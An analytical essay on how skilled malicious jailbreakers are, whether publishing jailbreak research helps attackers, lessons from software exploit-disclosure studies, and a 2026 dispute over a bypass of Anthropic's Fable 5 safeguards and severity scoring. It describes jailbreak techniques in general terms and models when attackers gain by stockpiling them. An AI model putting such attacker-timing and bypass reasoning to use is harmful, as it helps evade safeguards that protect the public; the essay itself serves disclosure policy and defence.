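In the essay's model, the chance that a jailbreak still works halves every *h* months. Its value rises by the same amount each time AI capabilities double, which happens every *τ* months. If using the jailbreak today is worth 1, the expected value of using it after a delay of *d* months is:

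2^(−*d*/*h*) × (1 + *d*/*τ*)

This is highest when *d* is about 1.44*h* − *τ*, or zero if that is negative. The paper sets *τ* at 4.3 months, based on how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete has been doubling. Under that assumption, an attacker gains by waiting only if the jailbreak's half-life is longer than about three months.

- With a half-life of one week, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately.
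- With a half-life of six months, the best delay is about four months, but it raises the expected value by only about a fifth.
- With a half-life of a year, the best delay is about 13 months, and the expected value nearly doubles.

Forum members told one another that working jailbreaks usually lasted a week or less, so there was no reason to save them. A private jailbreak could last much longer. The essay compares jailbreaks to secret software flaws and cites research that found those flaws survive for a median of about five years. But jailbreaks probably don't last as long, because an AI company can update its classifiers for every user at once, whereas a software company often has to wait for customers to install a fix.

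The equation also assumes that an attacker uses a jailbreak only once. The essay argues that using a jailbreak makes it more likely to be discovered, but a careful attacker could use one on a few valuable targets and still have it later. Criminals who need money have another reason not to wait. The essay says it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but gives no example.

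The UK AI Security Institute provides some evidence that a saved jailbreak could work on a later model. In data from a public contest, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks, so more capable models aren't automatically harder to fool. However, companies can improve their safeguards as they make models more capable.

The essay also suggests that some skilled groups haven't started jailbreaking because models have been too weak to help them. This may be true of some groups, but many state hacking groups already use commercial models, and the groups whose methods are public mostly used simple methods.

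### Why use a difficult jailbreak?

Criminals usually take the easiest route that works, which would explain why they use simple methods even if they have no better ones in reserve. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI expects attackers who are refused by one model to try others, as Boko Haram's members and Zhipu did. As long as simple techniques still work on some leading models, few attackers have reason to spend weeks on a better-protected one.

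This argument is more convincing for fraudsters than for an intelligence service that wants an ability only the best-guarded model has. It also describes attackers' current incentives, which would change if every company improved its safeguards.

Companies could test the two explanations by keeping copies of old models and their safeguards. If sophisticated new jailbreaks appear within days of a major release and also work on the old systems, attackers could have used them earlier and may have been saving them. If attackers adopt advanced methods only after simple lies stop working, or move to weaker models instead, it looks more likely that they use the easiest method that works.

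Evidence of undetected attackers would have to come from outside the companies' lists of banned accounts. For example, investigators might find code on a victim's computer that matches answers an AI company had logged for an account it never suspected. Several such cases involving elaborate jailbreaks would be a strong sign that known attackers are less skilled than undetected ones. If the accounts had used ordinary pretexts, the cases would suggest that companies miss some attackers but are right about how skilled attackers are.

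### A rough estimate of attackers' skill

Nobody has counted malicious users by skill, so the shares below are judgements based on the published cases. They cover only people who try to get past a refusal for a harmful purpose, with each person classified by the most advanced thing they do.

| Group | Main evidence | Rough share | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copiers of prompts | Exact copies in chat logs, requests on criminal forums and failed attempts on Gemini | 25% to 50% | Low |
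| Persistent improvisers | Most of the hackers, propagandists and armed-group members whose methods are public | 50% to 70% | Medium |
| Builders of automated systems | The GTG-1002 spies, Storm-2139, Xanthorox and the virologists' platform | 2% to 10% | Low |
| Discoverers of new techniques | Academic researchers and professional testers, but no clear criminal case | Under 1% | Low |

The share of jailbreakers who copy existing prompts is uncertain because companies have little reason to write about someone who pasted an old prompt and failed. Copying is probably more common among people who jailbreak for fun, since the chat logs that contain many exact copies come from the general public. Copiers are unlikely to succeed against the best-guarded models but may succeed against others. The UK AI Security Institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems.

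The evidence for the improvisers is better because it comes from several AI companies, criminal forums and interviews with former fighters. Improvising is also easy to learn. The novices in the 2024 experiment invented pretexts without seeing any examples, and Boko Haram's trainers taught commanders to do much the same.

Builders are few, but they matter because one system can serve many people, as the virologists' platform did. Their number will probably grow as free frameworks spread and AI models write more of the code. Some builders may therefore have less programming skill than it would once have taken to make their systems.

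Probably few people can discover techniques that defeat the strongest safeguards, since this takes experts a long time. It is much less certain how many of those people work for criminals or governments, because they would be better than anyone else at staying hidden. A well-funded group would need only one or two of them, and they could pass their techniques on to members without that skill.

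## Does academic publication help attackers?

There seems to be no published case of a criminal, spy or terrorist using a jailbreak that clearly came from an academic paper. This doesn't show that publication is harmless, because AI companies rarely publish the prompts that malicious users typed, and hackers do use other people's code when it is free and ready to run. Software security researchers have studied a similar question for about twenty years. Several of their studies suggest that publishing an attack makes real attacks start sooner, but the findings differ on whether it also causes more attacks.

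### How could anyone tell?

The most direct test is to look for traces of a published method in chat logs, forum posts or seized tools. Investigators have done parts of this. Google found hackers pasting public jailbreaks into Gemini, and Hughes and colleagues read thousands of forum threads, but clear traces are rare. When Sysdig reported its evidence of the contest pretext in June 2026, it believed nobody had fully documented hackers using a jailbreak to get attack code and then deploying that code.

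Another test is to compare when a paper described a technique with when people began misusing it. Anyone who misused the technique before then didn't learn it from the paper, while those who began soon afterwards may have learned it there or found it independently. Nobody appears to have made this comparison for jailbreaks. It would be difficult to make from threat reports, which often omit when a user first tried a particular method.

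A company could also measure whether misuse rises after a paper appears. It would count attempts to use the technique each week, before and after publication, and compare them with attempts to use a similar unpublished technique. No company seems to have released such a count.

Changes in detection could easily distort the result, because a new paper gives a company a reason to look for the technique it describes. Suppose hackers use a technique 100 times a week both before and after the paper, but the company detects 20 of those attempts a week before it and 60 afterwards. Recorded misuse would triple even though real misuse stayed the same. The company could correct for this by running its new detector on old logs. It would also have to exclude researchers and hobbyists who were only trying out what they had read.

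### How much does the silence prove?

Optimisation-based attacks should be the easiest academic method to spot in real misuse. In the best-known kind, the attacker adds a computer-generated string to the end of a harmful request. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) describes these strings as unintelligible, unlike jailbreaks that people write by hand. An investigator should notice a request for malware followed by apparent gibberish, but no published threat report appears to describe one.

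The closest thing to a direct case of academic publication helping attackers is in a security vendor's guide, *Deep Dive Into The Latest Jailbreak Techniques We've Seen In The Wild* (Sarig, 2025). The guide lists a named, published method but doesn't show who used it or for what.

Other academic methods would be harder to spot. Some use one language model to write jailbreaks for another, and many papers only propose new fictional scenarios, according to a 2025 critique on ICLR Blogposts, a site for machine-learning researchers. These methods can produce ordinary readable text, so a story taken from a paper would look the same in a log as one the hacker made up. The lack of cases is therefore fairly good evidence that hackers rarely use gibberish strings, but poor evidence about their use of academic methods in general.

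Finding no academic methods in a few dozen cases could make widespread use unlikely, but it couldn't rule out occasional use. Suppose companies had described 30 malicious users' jailbreaks in enough detail for a reader to recognise an academic method. If 5% of all malicious jailbreakers used such methods and the 30 were a random sample, there would be a 21% chance that none of the 30 did. If 10% used them, the chance would fall to 4%.

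Real cases aren't a random sample either, since skilled users are harder to catch. A company may also describe a successful method vaguely to keep others from copying it, so the most relevant cases could have the least detail.

Hughes and colleagues give a separate reason to expect few cases. They argue that the criminal underground has little ability to develop new kinds of attack because it lacks the money, skills and organisation for research. Academics, security companies and government agencies do most of this research. Criminals are better at adapting mature technology and building businesses around it, and most rely on scripts and other resources that others made.

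Publication could still help attackers indirectly. If criminals rarely invent techniques, they must get the advanced ones they eventually use from other people, and researchers are an obvious source. A technique might pass from a paper to a programmer, then to a free tool, and finally to a criminal who has never heard of the paper. Searching forums for the names of academic methods would miss this route.

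### Techniques that researchers took from users

Jailbreak techniques have often passed from users and attackers to researchers, rather than the reverse. Hobbyists were sharing "Do Anything Now" before Shen and colleagues collected it along with more than a thousand other jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues took some of the techniques they tested from forums. *FragBench* (2026), a set of test attacks split into harmless-looking parts, covers 22 hacking techniques and links each to real incidents, including the GTG-1002 espionage campaign and the malicious program HONESTCUE.

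The critique on ICLR Blogposts suggests that a typical paper offers attackers little new. Its author complains that researchers keep finding slightly better versions of known attacks, even though everyone already knows that role-play and disguised text can work. Researchers testing a model's defences still use an early optimisation-based attack more often than its improved successors. Some of the author's colleagues replied that even small advances build a community that might later make a breakthrough.

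A paper can help attackers even if it contains no new ideas. A study like Shen and colleagues' shows which of many scattered prompts work best. Someone looking for a jailbreak to copy would otherwise have to learn this by trial and error. Such a list becomes less useful as companies fix their models, but when first published it may help an unskilled person more than an original paper full of mathematics.

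### Hackers do adopt public code

The best evidence that publication can help attackers comes from free software. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a hacker, probably linked to China, who used two public frameworks, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Hexstrike let an AI agent switch between scanning tools while a separate memory system recorded what the agent had learned about the target. Strix used several agents to find weaknesses and check that they were real.

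Another group linked to China, UNC6201, tried to use a script from GitHub that registers AI accounts automatically. A group with its own programmers could presumably write a similar script, but has less reason to when a free one is available.

The frameworks organise an attack and the script gets around account checks, so none of these tools is a jailbreak. Google doesn't describe any of them as academic work. Still, they show that capable hackers search public websites for code that saves them time, which makes it more likely that they would use a good jailbreaking tool if they found one.

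Forum members may also have been interested in the research itself. Stevens lists "technical bypass research" among the developments that Bitsight followed, but it isn't clear whether this means forum members were reading academic papers or running their own experiments. Stevens doesn't name a paper that anyone used.

### An idea, a paper, code and a prompt

People who argue about "publishing a jailbreak" may have very different things in mind. The table separates four of them.

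| What the researcher releases | What an attacker still has to do | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| The general idea | Turn it into a method and test it | Skilled people who had not thought of it |
| A paper with a detailed method | Write the software or the prompts | People who build automated systems |
| Working code | Set it up, pay for access and adapt it to current models | People with some programming ability |
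| A ready prompt | Paste it in | Anyone who finds it |

Turning a paper into working code can take a long time. An expert needed several weeks to reproduce the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack, and most criminals would give up long before that. However, AI models can now write much of the code, so leaving code out of a paper probably delays a capable attacker less than it did a few years ago.

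Leaving code out also slows down defenders. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) found that 36% of the peer-reviewed papers it sampled on the security of language technology had not released usable code. It warns that attackers may benefit while well-meaning researchers rebuild an attack from its published description. But attackers have to rebuild it too, so the delay favours whoever is faster, and AI companies have more computing power and skilled staff than almost any criminal group.

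*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test standard from an AI industry consortium, recommends telling developers in general terms how their safeguards failed, while keeping exact prompts, reusable templates and automation code out of public view. Authorised auditors could inspect the full material to check the results.

### Who copies a ready prompt?

The closest thing to a direct test of copying is Tensor Trust, an online game. Players protected imaginary bank accounts with instructions to a language model, and tried to break into one another's accounts by sending text that would make the model grant access. Each player could read every attack on their own account and see whether it had worked. These attacks are more like prompt injections than jailbreaks, but both kinds of attack are text that anyone can copy.

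Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed 563,349 records of attacks and practice attempts from June 2023 to February 2024. They compared each attack a player had received with matching attacks that were circulating among similar players at the same time but had never reached that player. Of the attacks that broke their own defences, players used 10.0% against somebody else within a week, compared with only 0.03% of the matching attacks they had not received.

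Players rarely reused failed attacks or near misses, in which the model's reply looked like a success but didn't count under the rules. So they seem to have copied an attack because they knew it had worked. A paper that prints a prompt beside a high success rate gives readers similar information, although a player whose account has just been robbed has more convincing proof.

Reuse came mainly from players who were already attacking others. If the same is true outside the game, publishing a prompt is more likely to help existing attackers than to create new ones. In 23.2% of the successful attacks that tricked the model into granting access directly, the attacker had received the same text before first using it. Some of these players may have learned it elsewhere, so this is an upper estimate of how often attackers learned the text from being attacked.

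Defenders learned from the same records. After a successful attack, 78% of the owners who returned within a week changed their defences. The success rate of similar attacks against them then fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other players.

The 10% figure is weak evidence of how many readers would misuse a paper, because the game rewarded players for attacking, and nobody risked prison or harmed a real person. It is better evidence of which prompts people copy. Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether defenders could repair their systems just as well from a description of the technique, without the full text.

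### Does published exploit code lead to more attacks?

In software security, the closest equivalent to a ready-made jailbreak prompt is exploit code, a program that takes advantage of a particular flaw. A patch is an update that repairs the flaw. Defenders record flaws and attacks on a large scale, so researchers can study the effects of publication with far more data than they have for jailbreaks.

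Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction*, a series of reports on software flaws, gives the strongest figures against early publication. For the seventh volume, from 2021, the Cyentia Institute analysed almost 60,000 flaws that had become public since 2017, using records from nearly 500 organisations and attack data from security devices. Exploit code was available for 6.5% of the flaws, attackers had exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% were in both groups. Attackers had therefore exploited about 20% of the flaws with public exploit code, compared with about 2.6% of the others. But almost two thirds of the flaws attackers exploited had no known public exploit code.

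Exploited flaws with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without it, spread across six times as many organisations. When the code came out before the patch, attacks happened an average of 98 days earlier than when the patch came first.

Cyentia tested two ways in which early publication might have helped defenders:

- It might have made them install patches sooner. In fact they took an average of 63 days when exploit code came first and 53 days when the patch did.
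- It might have made existing attacks easier to detect, so that they only seemed to start earlier. In that case many detections should have followed as soon as security companies released a rule for spotting the attack. Less than 0.2% of recorded attacks fell on the first day, and the rules actually took longer to appear when exploit code came first.

The researchers conclude that early publication helps attackers more than defenders. They say they ruled out all other explanations, but they didn't test the obvious one that people tend to write exploit code for flaws that are easy to exploit in popular software, and attackers prefer the same flaws. Some people may also publish code before a patch because attacks have already begun. Either would link public code to attacks even if publication had no effect. Kenna, which commissioned the study, sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first,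 so it benefited if customers saw exploit code as a warning sign.

An earlier study found a more even trade-off. In LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra describe using 2.4 billion security alerts from 960 firms to compare flaws that were made public immediately with flaws that were first reported privately to the companies that could fix them. Immediate disclosure made attacks start sooner and spread further among the firms, but the attacks also ended sooner, and their total number was about the same. The researchers infer that defenders also responded faster, because attackers give up on a method when it stops working. They don't conclude that private reporting is always better.

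The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because announcing a flaw is different from releasing code that exploits it. Defenders can learn from an announcement what to protect. Working code helps attackers most when they couldn't have written it themselves. A paper that explains why a safeguard fails could differ in a similar way from a prompt that defeats it.

### Flaws that attackers already knew

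Attackers sometimes know about flaws before disclosure, as its supporters often say, but disclosure can spread that knowledge from a few attackers to many. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) summarises research by Bilge and Dumitraş, who found 18 flaws that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Once the flaws became public, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times.

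Patches can also reveal flaws to attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that a patch for a previously unknown flaw led to a spike in attacks. Publicly known flaws without a patch attracted fewer attacks, on average, than flaws with one. A likely reason for the spike is that attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. They can't do this with a model that runs only on a company's own computers, so fixing a jailbreak should reveal less.

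All of these studies depend on knowing when attacks began, and those dates can be badly wrong. In their first measurement, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that 40% of their dates for the start of attacks were actually the dates when someone had published exploit code, because one of their data collectors had confused the two. Anyone using such data to study publication would find that attacks begin on the day the code appears, regardless of when they began. Even after the correction, only 15.7% of the 3,758 exploited flaws had any evidence of when a patch became available.

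Defenders can also use public exploit code. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) presents a tool that turns it into rules for finding attacks in a company's records. For 33 serious flaws, exploit code had been public for a median of 22 days before anyone published a detection rule. A tool like this could shorten the period when attackers have the code but defenders have no published rule for detecting its use.

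Disclosing more software flaws doesn't necessarily lead to more attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic gave some large US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws in their own and open-source software. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) found that these companies more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, compared with Chinese companies without access. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, and the number they exploited didn't rise.

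The companies fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, so this is evidence that defenders can safely disclose more when they can also fix the flaws they find. It is weak evidence on whether it is safe to publish an attack that nobody can yet stop. Mosk also could not see whether customers had installed the patches.

### When does publication favour attackers?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains why publication can help defenders in one field and attackers in another. How much attackers gain depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or from one another, and on whether they can understand and use it. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", where they are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves.

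The benefit to defenders depends on the same things, and also on whether a good solution exists and whether someone develops it and gets people to adopt it. Software flaws are usually easy to fix, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete solution was to stop using a master-key system, which meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world.

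A common argument for publishing is that another researcher would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this argument and ask what they would want everyone in their field to do. Otherwise each could use the others as an excuse, and all of them would publish.

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security. The main reason it gives is that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals had used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and people's habit of trusting a familiar voice can't be patched the way software can.

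This conclusion doesn't automatically apply to jailbreaks. Shevlane and Dafoe were mostly thinking about AI systems that people could misuse, such as early text generators. A jailbreak exploits a weakness in a product that the company can change, so in this respect it is more like a software flaw. Their framework is still useful because it shows which differences between the two matter.

It also suggests that most known malicious jailbreakers would learn little from a paper about false stories. Publishing code for an automated attack could do considerable harm even if very few attackers read the paper, because the few who build such systems could pass the benefit on to many customers.

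### Are jailbreaks easier to fix than software?

Exploit code keeps working on every machine that lacks the patch, and users can take a long time to install one. In Kenna Security's data, organisations took about 22 days to fix half of their flaws in Google and Microsoft products, but about 900 days for Linux and SAP. An AI company can repair its model without waiting for users to install anything. Publishing a jailbreak should therefore be less harmful than publishing exploit code, as long as the company has time to act first and the model isn't open-weight.

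However, jailbreak fixes are often less complete than a good software patch, which removes the flaw. According to the critique on ICLR Blogposts, blocking a particular jailbreak doesn't fix the underlying weakness, so a small change may get past the new safeguard. In 2023, Shen and colleagues revived old jailbreaks by changing a tenth of the words.

Publishing a ready-made jailbreak prompt helps the most people, but a company can block it quickly. Fewer people can use a general technique, though those who can may keep writing new prompts from it until the company finds a broader fix. Removing the exact prompt from a paper therefore limits immediate copying but does less to stop skilled attackers.

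### Jailbreaks that work on several models

Exploit code normally works on one product, whereas a jailbreak sometimes works on models from several companies. Even some of the gibberish strings have transferred from one model to another, which surprised researchers. If someone reports a jailbreak to one company and publishes it after that company fixes its model, attackers may still be able to use it on other companies' models.

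Attackers who switch models would benefit most from publication, because FAR.AI's tests showed that public techniques still defeat some leading models but not others. Developers of the best-guarded models may think a technique is worth publishing if their own models resist it, even though it is still dangerous for everyone else.

The search for a gibberish string usually requires a model's parameters, which companies keep secret for their leading models. An attacker would have to run the search on an open-weight model, and it is far from certain that the string would transfer to other models. Transfer also helps defenders, since a company can learn about a weakness in its own model from an attack on someone else's.

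### Would attackers find the same jailbreaks anyway?

Publishing another simple pretext gives attackers almost nothing, because even novices can invent one themselves. But few criminals would have found the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on their own.

Most jailbreaks probably lie somewhere in between, and nobody seems to have measured how often different people find the same one. Companies that pay for reports of jailbreaks could estimate this from duplicate reports. Suppose two teams work separately and each finds 20 jailbreaks. If both teams found ten of the same ones, teams of this ability could probably find about 40 in total (20 × 20 ÷ 10), and a similar criminal team would have about a 50% chance of finding any particular one. If they found only one in common, the total is probably about 400 and the chance is about 5%.

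The estimate assumes that the teams don't share sources and that all jailbreaks are equally easy to find. Real teams read the same papers and forums, which would produce more duplicates and make jailbreaks look scarcer than they are.

The case for publishing individual jailbreaks is weakest when a model has many of them. If a model has only 40, attackers might well have found the published one anyway, and repairing it removes a noticeable part of the problem. If it has 400, attackers probably learn something new from the publication, and repairing that jailbreak leaves 399 others. A paper that helped companies repair a whole class of jailbreaks at once could still be worth publishing.

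## What have recent disclosure decisions assumed about attackers?

In June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because researchers had found a way around its safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much the bypass would help a hacker. Similar disagreements affect the rules on who may report or publish a jailbreak. These disagreements depend largely on how many attackers already know a given method and how well they could manage without it, and nobody has measured either.

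### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards because it was meant for general use. Anthropic gave Mythos only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

Within days, according to CNAS, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. The government called its source a "highly credible trusted partner". When Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from the model, including those living in the United States. It had never restricted an AI model this way. Anthropic couldn't quickly check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models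 for everyone on 12 June.

Anthropic responded the same day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern, and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the method was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed turned up a few minor flaws that were already known.

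Anthropic later reviewed Amazon's report with Amazon and the government. The researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

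Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, and Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead. Anthropic says testers at the Commerce Department's AI centre agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

The government first let some US organisations use Mythos again. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes these organisations as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government then lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

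### What each side assumed

*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an essay in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, summarizes the government's concern that the ability to jailbreak a leading model into helping with cyberattacks could threaten national security in the wrong hands. To justify an immediate restriction, the government had to assume that attackers could obtain the jailbreak, or find it themselves, before Anthropic fixed it, and that it would give them something they didn't already have.

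The government had some reason for caution even if the first results were minor. Someone who got past all of Fable's safeguards would have the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for selected Mythos users. Jailbreaks can also be extended. The UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and made it work for longer tasks by AI agents within days, according to Anthropic's documentation for Fable, which CNAS cites. Anthropic maintains that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

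An order against foreign nationals would not have stopped an American criminal. Officials may still have been worried about Americans too. Export controls, which are designed to keep technology from foreigners, may just have been the quickest legal tool available.

Anthropic assumed that attackers would use whatever tool worked best, so a jailbreak would matter only if it gave them more than other models could. Its tests support this for the flaws in Amazon's report, but they don't show what the same prompts might have found in other code. Anthropic also had a strong commercial interest in the result. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who built Microsoft's first programme to reward people who report flaws, read the report at Anthropic's request and said she was not paid. In remarks quoted by Willison (2026), she argued that the prompts worked because they were requests for defensive help,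 and that Anthropic couldn't remove the model's ability to answer them without making it worse at fixing bugs.

The exploit demonstration is harder to describe as routine defence, because Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities it intends Fable's classifiers to block. The demonstration may have given attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, but it still showed that the safeguards had failed.

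Anthropic also relied on being able to catch attackers afterwards. It requires Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no leading company could release a new model. This is a fair objection to a rule that treats all jailbreaks alike, but it isn't evidence of how dangerous this jailbreak was.

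CNAS proposes a standing process in which the Commerce Department's AI centre and the National Security Agency would reproduce a reported jailbreak, test it on models across the industry and then decide on a response. In June, such a test could have shown whether weaker models were adequate substitutes for Fable before the government restricted it.

### How Anthropic's severity scale works

After Fable returned, Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels run from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores.

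The first axis, capability gain, measures how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. If there is no gain, the assessor stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

The gain a jailbreak gives attackers can shrink as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have given attackers a major gain. Every scanner can now detect the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

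Breadth is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one flaw scores zero. Breadth matters partly because an attack often has several steps, and a broad jailbreak is more likely to help with all of them.

Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into an attack. A jailbreak that works on the first or second try scores high, while one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low.

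Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain a jailbreak technique. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes three levels: the technique is already public, testers could find it with ordinary effort, or it requires specialist work and confidential reporting.

Assessors can raise the final level above the one the scores produce, but they can't lower it. They might raise it if no fix is possible soon, or if combining the jailbreak with another makes it more dangerous.

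If Anthropic's tests were right, the bypass in Amazon's report provided no capability gain, so it would be CJS-0 whatever its other scores. But asking a model to read code and fix flaws could work on many programs, so an assessor who judged the method by one set of results might miss a more dangerous use.

CNAS suggests a scale with four axes. Two of them, the range of requests a jailbreak works on and the danger of what it unlocks, resemble Anthropic's. The third is whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task by an AI agent. The fourth is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, where CNAS distinguishes between publishing a technique and publishing the prompt itself.

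Resilient Cyber compares Anthropic's draft to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The essay cites research that found organisations did no better choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS score alone than choosing at random. One reason is that the score doesn't reflect whether attackers are exploiting a flaw. Anthropic's four axes don't measure this either, although the company says active use would count towards its most urgent response.

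Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale run by the companies whose models it grades. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A shared system would make it harder for each company to use its own definition of "severe". But the Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the companies would still set the standard for their own products.

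### Scoring a jailbreak before and after publication

Suppose an expert spends months developing a jailbreak that gives substantial help with many kinds of hacking but takes skill to use. The scores in the table, out of 4 on each axis, and the ranges for their totals are invented. Totals of 1 to 4 are low, 5 to 8 medium, 9 to 12 high and 13 to 16 critical.

| Situation | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Total | Level |
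|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert reports it privately | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 7 | Medium |
| The expert publishes the method | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 11 | High |
| The expert also publishes software that runs it | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 14 | Critical |

Publishing the method changes only the jailbreak's discoverability, but that is enough to raise its level by one. The software raises the level again because people no longer need much skill to use the jailbreak. If the company then fixes the model completely, the jailbreak no longer helps attackers and its level falls to CJS-0.

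Discoverability is harder to score for a simple jailbreak. Under Anthropic's draft, a technique gets full marks if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public, but zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A simple false story that someone reports privately could meet both conditions. Scoring it zero makes publication appear to increase the danger greatly, while giving it full marks implies that publication changes nothing. The right score depends on whether attackers already know the story or could easily invent it, which is often what people disagree about when they argue over disclosure.

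### Confidentiality agreements

Companies have paid outsiders to find jailbreaks for several years. In an early bounty programme, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk fields such as chemical and biological weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that both Anthropic and OpenAI now run bounties for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction. Researchers must be accepted, sign a confidentiality agreement and submit findings without seeing how the company will grade them.

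These agreements can last indefinitely. Anthropic's agreement forbids researchers from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, "even resolved ones", while OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Researchers who find a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the other companies.

The main reason for secrecy is the risk that someone will misuse a flaw before it is fixed. Anthropic's policy on ordinary security flaws supports researchers' right to publish. To prevent harm to customers and others, it asks them to coordinate the timing with the company and wait for its written confirmation. The risk of misuse before a fix justifies delaying publication, but not permanent secrecy. A company could defend permanent secrecy by arguing that a small change might make an old jailbreak work again.

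Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the agreements protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. They also suspect that some companies ignore reports for fear of being sued, because a record that a company knew about a danger could later help prove negligence. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the company's model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. The only reply was automated. This fits their suspicion, but it could also mean that the company had too few people reading reports.

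Anthropic has more open rules for jailbreaks that get Fable to help with hacking. Anyone can report one without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic does not pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to the political pressure that followed the suspension. Another possible reason is that instructions for a weapon remain dangerous after the company fixes the jailbreak that produced them, though that would justify keeping only the model's answers secret and not the existence of the jailbreak.

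Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says these programmes don't suit jailbreaks, which take long-term work across several disciplines to fix, and it relies instead on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after learning from a few examples. When they tried Google's buttons, they found no way to describe a jailbreak method and got no acknowledgement. Even if repairs are slow, that is a better argument for delaying publication than for having no reporting channel, because Google could use a private report to look for accounts already using the method.

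### When does publication reduce misuse?

Whether publishing a jailbreak increases or reduces misuse depends on how many attackers already know about it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 people would each misuse a jailbreak once a week if they knew about it, and some of them already know. If nobody publishes it, the company takes 50 weeks to discover and fix it. If a researcher publishes it, all 100 people learn about it immediately, but the company fixes it sooner.

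Say ten of the 100 already know the jailbreak, and the company needs one week to fix it after publication. The other 90 people can use it for that week, which adds 90 cases of misuse. But the fix stops the original ten from using it for the remaining 49 weeks, which prevents 490 cases. Overall, publication reduces misuse by 400 cases. The table shows the change in misuse over the 50 weeks under other assumptions.

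| Share of attackers who already know | Fixed in 1 week | Fixed in 10 weeks | Fixed in 30 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 more | 950 more | 2,950 more |
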